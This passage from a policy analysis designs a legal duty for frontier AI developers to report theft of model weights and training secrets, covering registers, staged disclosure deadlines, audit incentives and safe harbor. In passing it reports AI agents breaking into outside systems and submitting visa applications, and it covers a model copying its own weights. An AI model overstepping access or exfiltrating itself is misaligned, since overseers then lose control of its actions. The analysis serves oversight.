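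Published know-how should not count, and neither should a method that a competitor discovers independently. Trade-secret law has a similar exclusion. It also requires reasonable precautions, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes, but lawmakers should not copy that requirement, because a developer with careless security could then argue that it had no trade secret and therefore nothing to report.

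The exception should also cover only deliberate publication. If someone accidentally posts a recipe on a public website, the developer should not be able to avoid reporting on the grounds that it was public.

A developer does not need to protect weights it has released for public download, but the methods behind them and the weights of its next model may still be secret.

The most debatable exclusion is ordinary distillation. Toner says it clearly helps Chinese developers, so a trigger that excludes it would miss one of the main ways AI capabilities spread. But a trigger designed for break-ins is a poor fit for distillation, because the developer would have to guess which customers were training a competing model.

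The government has started to deal with distillation separately. IAPS's *Scaling Securely*, a page from an AI policy think tank, mentions a White House memo on the subject and a proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026. The exclusion should cover only the answers that users of the service are meant to see. Hacking an account to question an unreleased model should count as an intrusion.

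### Too many reports, too vague, too expensive?

Critics of broad reporting duties worry that agencies will be overwhelmed by unimportant reports. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI security followed the same pattern, one serious theft could be hard to spot among hundreds of minor reports.

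This is a good argument against requiring an individual report for every near miss. It has less force against a rule that covers only weights and the most valuable secrets, because there are few frontier developers and each has a limited number of such secrets. Mitch and colleagues expect that a regulator could deal with so few companies more directly than in industries with thousands.

Vague wording is a more serious problem, because companies can use it to avoid reporting. According to Wei and Heim, when US regulators were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers, or said that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the same problems regulators had identified.

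An AI developer could likewise dispute whether a stolen method was valuable. A register would prevent much of this, since the developer would already have stated whether the method was valuable. Some disputes over unregistered secrets would remain, so the agency would need to publish examples.

Mandatory disclosure can burden developers with paperwork and lawsuits. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, policy analyst Adam Thierer warns that disclosure mandates can backfire by producing information that isn't very useful. He wants a narrower focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, and expects the risk of litigation to make a broad mandate hard to pass. The Future Society, a nonprofit, replies in the same article that a well-designed system reduces that risk, because a company that is sued has to show it acted reasonably.

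Both could be right, depending on whether a court can see the report. A short notice of a rare event should require little paperwork. Keeping good enough records to know what an intruder did probably costs more, but a developer that takes theft seriously needs those records anyway.

A badly written disclosure duty could lead developers to keep worse records. Wei and Heim note that companies may document less if they fear that documents will be used against them. A rule that required proof of copying would add to this temptation, because a developer with poor logs could avoid reporting. The rule should instead presume copying when an intruder had access to weights, and exempt the developer from reporting if its logs show otherwise.

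### An illustrative clause

The clause below puts these choices together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are examples.

1. A frontier developer is a company that has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has spent more than $1 billion on AI development in the past 12 months. A frontier model is one whose completed or planned training exceeds 10^26 operations, including unreleased versions and copies saved during training.
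2. A frontier developer must report to the responsible agency when it knows or reasonably believes that one of these events has occurred, at the company or at a supplier:
   - Someone copied a frontier model's weights without permission, or had unauthorized access that allowed copying, unless the developer's records rule copying out.
   - A frontier model copied its own weights outside the developer's control, or tried to do so outside a test designed to provoke this.
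   - Someone read, heard, recorded or received a covered design secret without permission.
   - Someone with permission to use a covered design secret moved it to an unapproved place or passed it to an outsider.
3. A design secret is an unpublished method, setting, result, piece of code or hardware design for building, training or running frontier models. The clause covers it if it is on the developer's register, or if everything taken in the incident would together save an outsider at least $50 million on a training run as large as the developer's largest.
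4. The developer must register every secret that meets the $50 million test by itself, and every method that would substantially improve a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.
5. The developer must report whether or not anyone has been harmed, and whoever was responsible.
6. The duty does not apply to material the developer deliberately published, answers from a public service to its users, former employees' general knowledge, honest mistakes that stayed inside the company, or invited testing within the agreed rules.
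7. The developer must summarize near misses every quarter.

On a $500 million run, a method would have to improve efficiency by about 11 percent to meet the value test by itself. The fourth paragraph of the clause covers cheap but dangerous methods, which the formula undervalues. It is also the vaguest part, and an agency would have to define "substantially."

### Testing the clause on real incidents

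The table assumes that the clause covered each company at the time. In 2023, probably no company had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, so a compute threshold alone would have excluded both OpenAI and Google. The spending test would have covered Google but possibly not OpenAI.

| Incident | Would the developer have to report? | Is that the right result? |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's discussion forum | Probably. The hacker copied details of its technology, though their value is unknown. | Yes |
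| Ding's copying of Google files | Yes. Ding moved hardware and software designs to a personal account. | Yes |
| Hacktron's entry into OpenAI accounts | No, if the testers kept to the program's rules | Probably |
| Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems | Yes, if the testers broke the rules, as Anthropic says, and the Slack messages contained covered secrets | Possible false alarm |
| Recorder in OpenAI's conference room | Yes, if staff had probably discussed covered secrets there | Possible false alarm |
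| Leaks of LLaMA and an older Mistral model | No. Both models were too small. | Miss, but the leaks were already public |
| DeepSeek's alleged distillation of OpenAI's models | No. The clause excludes it. | Deliberate omission |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | No. OpenAI lost no weights or secrets, as far as is known. | Miss |
| Break-ins during Irregular's tests | No, for the same reason | Miss |
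| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | No, for the same reason | Miss |
| Anthropic's model and the visa applications | No, for the same reason | Miss |

The possible false alarms would have added little burden, because Anthropic told federal officials about Cathedral anyway and OpenAI went to the FBI about the recorder. Cathedral's researchers had also reported themselves, but the agency could still have warned other developers about the weaknesses in the outside software.

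In all four serious misses, a developer's model did something to an outsider, so lawmakers could not fix them by adding a few words about theft. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that Anthropic's model submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them, and the model compromised none of its systems, so even a rule about break-ins would not have covered the incident.

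These incidents need a separate duty, based on what the model did and whom it affected. Arnold and Llerena's broader principle suits them better than it suits theft, because a model's unexpected behavior can reveal a risk nobody anticipated. Combining both duties in one definition would make each harder to write clearly.

The clause would require a report from the private developer in the 2027 example, provided the recipe was valuable enough. The intruder opened it with a stolen login, so the missing logs would not matter. If the thief was instead a researcher whose job included reading the recipe, the developer would not have to report the theft until it had reason to believe that the documents had left the company or that the researcher had told someone what was in them. If the researcher memorized the important parts, the developer might never have reason to believe either.

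## Who is told, how soon, and how reports are protected

The illustrative clause sends reports to "the responsible agency" but doesn't specify which agency that should be, how soon it should be told, or who else may read the report. These choices determine how useful a report can be. They also affect whether developers report at all, because a company that expects a report to hurt it may prefer not to look for incidents.

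### What each recipient could do

The table assumes that someone has stolen an unpublished training method and nothing else.

| Recipient | What it could do with the news | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Security agencies, such as the FBI and CISA | Look for the thief, secure evidence, warn other likely targets | May not know what the method is worth |
| AI regulator | Judge what someone could build with the method, and how soon | Usually can't search a home or make an arrest |
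| State office | Enforce state law, pass the news on | Few means of dealing with a foreign thief |
| Other developers | Look for the same intruder, fix the same weakness | They compete with the victim |
| Affected third parties, such as a supplier | Repair the system the thief came through | Often there are none |
| Investors | Reconsider what the company is worth | Can't limit the damage |
| The public | Press for better security | The thief reads the news too |

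Security agencies and other developers can do the most in the first few days after an incident. Kolt and colleagues say that a government body that receives reports needs strong information security, the technical competence to understand the reports, the resources and legal authority to act on them, and independence.

No single American agency clearly has all four. CISA is used to helping victims and warning other targets, while the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is probably better at judging a training method. Kolt and colleagues suggest that different agencies could receive different kinds of information. But a developer in the middle of an emergency should have to send only one notice, which CISA could receive and forward to the FBI and the center the same day.

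The White House's Super Intelligence Force is already designing a reporting process and can bring several agencies together quickly, but it lacks independence. The Pentagon official in charge of the design took the job while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. A developer in Anthropic's position might reasonably fear that the government would use a report against it.

State offices are a poor first choice for receiving reports of such thefts. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security matters. If a report stays in a state agency with limited authority, the developer has to write it but the public benefits little. A federal agency could forward reports to states that need them.

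### What early publicity could cost

An immediate public announcement can warn the thief, as it might have done in the recorder case, and can attract other attackers before the company has fixed the weakness. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes how fear of further attacks may tempt companies to manipulate an incident's details to delay the announcement.

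Public disclosure carries another risk when the stolen material is a design secret. A statement that someone has stolen the recipe for the company's next model would help a thief who doesn't know which of 40 stolen documents matters, or who is trying to convince a buyer that they are genuine.

Mandatory public disclosure may also lead companies to withhold other bad news from investors. In *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024) found that the risk of a share-price crash rose after states adopted these laws. Managers seemed to be holding back other bad news so that the market would not overreact when they had to disclose a breach. The study covered breaches of personal data, but managers would have at least as much reason to fear the market's reaction to the theft of a training recipe.

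Permanent secrecy has drawbacks too. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, helped people understand the Hugging Face breach because the discussion was public. Outsiders could learn less from a theft, since nobody should publish the stolen method, but voters and legislators still need to know how common thefts are and whether developers keep making the same mistakes.

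### A report in three stages

A rule can stage disclosure so that each recipient gets the information when they can use it. The deadlines suggested below all run from the day the developer reasonably believes a theft has occurred.

| Stage | Deadline | Contents | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief notice | 72 hours, or 24 if the danger is continuing | When the company noticed, how the thief got in if known, the type of material, whether the thief may still have access | CISA, the FBI and the Commerce center, in confidence |
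| Fuller report | 30 days, with updates if important facts change | The course of the theft, which registered secrets it affected, gaps in the logs, what the company has fixed | The same agencies, in confidence |
| Public summary | 12 months | The kind of theft, the weakness behind it, the lessons for others | Everyone |

The first deadline is short because investigators must secure evidence before it disappears and the same intruder may be inside other companies. A 24-hour deadline makes sense if an intruder still has access or a suspect may leave the country. Otherwise 72 hours is enough, and it would match CIRCIA, the defense clause and the New York and Illinois laws, so a developer could send much the same notice under each.

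Arnold and Llerena would allow more time for many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that companies can focus on containing the damage. If a full report would interfere with that work, they suggest a simple notice first and the full report later. A brief notice should be compulsory even when nothing seems urgent, because one company can rarely tell whether others are affected. In Irregular's tests, for example, each of the four developers knew only its own part of what had happened.

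The fuller report can wait a month, because an earlier deadline would mostly produce guesses. The Commerce center might need the report to estimate how far a stolen method would advance a foreign rival, but a few weeks' delay will rarely change that estimate.

The agency should write the public summary, since the company would want to make the theft sound minor. By the time the agency publishes it, the company should have fixed the weakness, and the attack method may have become less useful. The summary need not name the developer, though readers will often be able to guess. Prosecutors could ask for a longer delay, but they should have to renew the request in writing, or the delay could easily become permanent.

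In the 2027 example, the private developer discovered the break-in on April 12, so its brief notice would be due on April 15, the fuller report on May 12, and the public summary in April 2028. If the company had not yet blocked the stolen login, it would have to send the notice by April 13.

A listed developer would still have to report a material theft under Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K. A new rule could make this requirement less awkward by letting CISA ask the Attorney General for a delay on the company's behalf.

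### Why a company might look less hard

A company can report only the thefts it knows about. If each discovery leads to legal bills, bad publicity and awkward questions from officials, the company has a reason to spend less on looking for thefts.

In *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (2015; journal version 2016), Laube and Böhme mathematically model two identical companies that each decide how much to spend on security. A breach at one can spread to the other, and a company that detects a breach then chooses whether to report it.

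Reporting costs the company an amount *q*, which covers paperwork and lost reputation. If it stays silent, a regulator audits it with probability *a*. An audit that uncovers an unreported breach costs the company *q* plus a penalty *S*. Silence therefore costs *a*(*q* + *S*) on average, and a company that cares only about money will report if:

a(q + S) ≥ q, which means a ≥ q / (q + S)

Without audits, no penalty is high enough to make companies report incidents, because they never have to pay it. If the penalty equals the cost of reporting, the regulator has to audit half of all companies. Laube and Böhme calculate that Germany, with about 80,000 companies of more than 50 employees, would have needed over 40,000 audits, which they consider excessive.

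Frontier developers are few enough for a regulator to audit all of them every year. The next table shows the lowest audit rate that would make reporting a theft worthwhile for a developer under three maximum penalties, assuming the developer would otherwise hide it for a year. The two costs of reporting are invented.

| Maximum penalty | Audit rate needed if reporting costs $50 million | If reporting costs $5 million |
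|---|---|---|
| California's law: $1 million | 98% | 83% |
| FRONTIER Act: $365 million | 12% | 1.4% |
| Moran's bill: $730 million | 6% | 0.7% |

A developer's incentive to report an incident depends only on the ratio between the penalty for not reporting and the harm the developer suffers from reporting. Reducing that harm to a tenth has the same effect as making the penalty ten times as large, without punishing anyone. This is a strong argument for keeping the early reports confidential.

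The figures are too optimistic for design secrets because the model assumes that an audit uncovers every breach. An auditor may find no trace of an employee who read a recipe and described it to a rival. Suppose auditors visit every year but discover only one hidden theft in ten. The penalty would then have to be at least nine times the cost of reporting, or $450 million for a report that costs $50 million. The FRONTIER Act's maximum would be too low. If confidentiality reduced the cost to $5 million, a penalty of $45 million would be enough.

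The audits in the model also cannot distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. Both pay the penalty, so raising it also hurts honest companies that missed a breach. Even good detection systems miss some attacks. Laube and Böhme assume that these systems miss one in five, and call that assumption optimistic.

Penalizing companies for not knowing about a breach at least gives them a reason to look for one. In *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme model companies that choose how much to spend on detecting breaches and how much on preventing them. Under an enforced reporting duty, the companies spend more on detection and less on prevention than would be best for them collectively, and higher penalties increase detection spending further.

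That result seems to contradict the worry that companies will look less hard for breaches, but its assumptions fit design secrets badly. It assumes that the regulator audits every company and finds every unreported breach. In the numerical example, a breach that the company misses also costs it 25 times as much as one it detects, because the attacker goes on to compromise more of the network. When a recipe is stolen, however, most of the damage is done by the time the thief leaves. And if auditors have to rely on the company's own logs, they will find less at a company that keeps fewer. Under those conditions, a developer could gain by not looking for breaches.

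The benefits of reporting are also uncertain. In the 2015 model, compulsory reporting lowers total costs only when breaches spread easily between companies, reporting costs little, detection is good, and the agency effectively shares what it learns. Laube and Böhme found no evidence on how effective agencies are. But the model counts only the companies' own costs. A stolen training method could also endanger people outside the industry, so the case for reporting is stronger than the model suggests.

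### Logs, audits and late reports

The most direct remedy is to require every developer to keep certain records. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a company has an incentive to skip a risk assessment, or do it badly, if the assessment can trigger a report and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

The records for weights should cover every access and every large transfer out of the network. Those for registered design secrets should cover who opened, copied or shared a document. Developers should keep these records for at least two years, since Ding's first uploads were 19 months old when Google found them. Logs cannot capture a conversation or a photograph of a screen, and a complete record of what researchers read would intrude on their working lives. Limiting the detailed logs to registered secrets would reduce that intrusion.

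Audits should test whether a developer can notice a theft. With the developer's permission, auditors could place a false training recipe among the real ones, copy it out of the developer's systems by a common method, and see whether anyone raises the alarm. They could also check how staff responded to past warnings. The regulator could then penalize a developer for missing logs or ignored alerts, but spare one that monitored its systems properly and still missed a skilled thief. This largely solves the problem of telling concealment from honest ignorance.

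A single fixed fine for late notice gives a company no reason to report once it has missed the deadline. A daily fine does give it a reason, but after a year the total may be so large that the company stays silent and hopes nobody finds out. The rule could solve this by setting a much lower fine for a company that reports the theft before anyone else reveals it. The discount should shrink the longer the company waits, or companies would have little reason to report on time.

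Employees can make discovery more likely when logs and auditors fail. In the model, each person who knows about a hidden theft works like an additional audit. If whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery from 10 to 30 percent a year, the penalty needed to make a developer disclose an incident when reporting it would cost $50 million would fall from $450 million to about $117 million.

Experience in aviation supports having several sources. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

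California protects only certain employees who work on catastrophic risk. A rule about theft should also protect security staff, researchers, contractors and suppliers' employees, since any of them may be the first to know about a theft. It should direct them to a secure government channel and discourage them from taking secret documents as proof, because otherwise a thief could claim to be a whistleblower.

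### Safe harbor and the example of aviation

A safe harbor protects those who report an incident from some of its legal consequences. American aviation has used one for half a century, adopting it after a warning circulated only within one company.

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

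The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, paid for a reporting system and asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run it. NASA's analysts remove identifying details from each report, return the name slip to the reporter, and keep no copy of it. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that the system had never had a breach of confidentiality under NASA.

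The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within 10 days, acted inadvertently, and had no violation in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached. The FAA can also act on anything it learns from another source.

Reports of minor aviation incidents are kept confidential, but the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings. Federal law (49 U.S.C. 1154(b)) bars the use of any part of the board's reports in a civil suit for damages over the accident.

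NASA has sent over 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports it received. The reports contributed to changes including a 1981 rule against distracting cockpit crews at critical moments. NASA admits nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

Railroads provide better evidence, because researchers studied their reporting system, which was modeled on NASA's, from the beginning. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, studied test sites at four railroads for five years each. Employees reported close calls to an outside body, which removed their names. Teams of managers, union members and federal inspectors then looked for the causes and recommended changes.

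Derailments fell by 20 to 41 percent at three of the four sites, though not all of the decreases were statistically significant. At one of these sites, the 30 percent decrease came in periods when employees were using the system heavily. Detailed reports were more useful for guiding improvements than large numbers of reports.

Four sites are a small sample, and other changes at those railroads could explain part of the improvement. By 2019 the system had eight member railroads, but both freight companies from the original test had left. The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) has since evaluated a pilot at a railroad in Class I, the industry's largest category.

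AI developers could copy this model most directly for near misses. An engineer who finds that a server holding weights was open to the internet for a week is in much the same position as a pilot who flew too low but landed safely. A completed theft is closer to an accident, for which aviation does not rely on voluntary, anonymous reports.

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely succeed both in producing safety lessons and in holding companies responsible, because people are reluctant to confess to an agency that can fine them. This suggests that CISA should receive the reports and a separate office should punish developers that fail to report. That office could learn whether and when a report arrived, but not what it contained.

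The safe harbor should protect the report but not shield the developer from legal action over the theft itself. Nobody could use an honest, timely report as evidence against the developer. Moran's bill has the same rule, and CIRCIA's protections are similar. Customers and shareholders could still sue over careless security if they proved it with other evidence. Complete immunity would let a company with poor security escape responsibility by filing a report, though developers would find it more attractive. A developer that lied in its report or hid the theft before reporting it should lose the protection.

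### Keeping the reports safe

A collection of incident reports would attract spies. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken anything, but the break-in is a reason to collect as little information as possible.

Officials rarely need to know the stolen method, so a report can identify it only by its codeword on the register. The agency should encrypt the reports, store them apart from its ordinary email and document systems, and record who opens them. If someone steals a report, the agency should have to notify the developer that filed it.

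Legislators need some information from the reports to judge whether the law works. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to share reports with governors and legislatures, partly because shared facts may help them agree on policy. A regular briefing without company names or technical details would be enough for most members. A few committee leaders could read individual reports in a secure room. If the danger is serious, they could do so as soon as a report arrives. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, so copies should not leave the room.

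Allied governments may be dealing with the same thief. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission and member states share information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them, and they recommend the UK's AI Security Institute as a source of expertise. The United States could offer its own warnings in exchange. Some allies have their own AI companies to promote, so American agencies should share how the thief got in but not what the thief took.

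The same distinction works for deciding what to tell other developers. Kolt and colleagues would share information about incidents and safeguards with them, but reserve information about training techniques for governments. They acknowledge that the two kinds of information overlap. A warning that named a compromised supplier might be harmless, but one that explained which research team the intruder was looking for might reveal a great deal.

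Sharing between competitors can also raise antitrust problems. A meeting about a stolen recipe could easily turn to release dates, prices or how fast each company plans to train its next model. If CISA relays the warnings, the developers don't have to meet. In 2015 Congress protected companies from antitrust claims over sharing information about cyber threats, but it set that protection to expire. A new rule should therefore include its own exemption, limited to information about how attackers get in and how to stop them.

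Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who contribute information should receive it, which would discourage companies from benefiting without contributing. A strict version of this rule could leave a startup exposed to an attack that all its larger competitors knew about. Urgent warnings should go to every developer at risk, and the agency could reserve its more detailed analysis for those that contribute.
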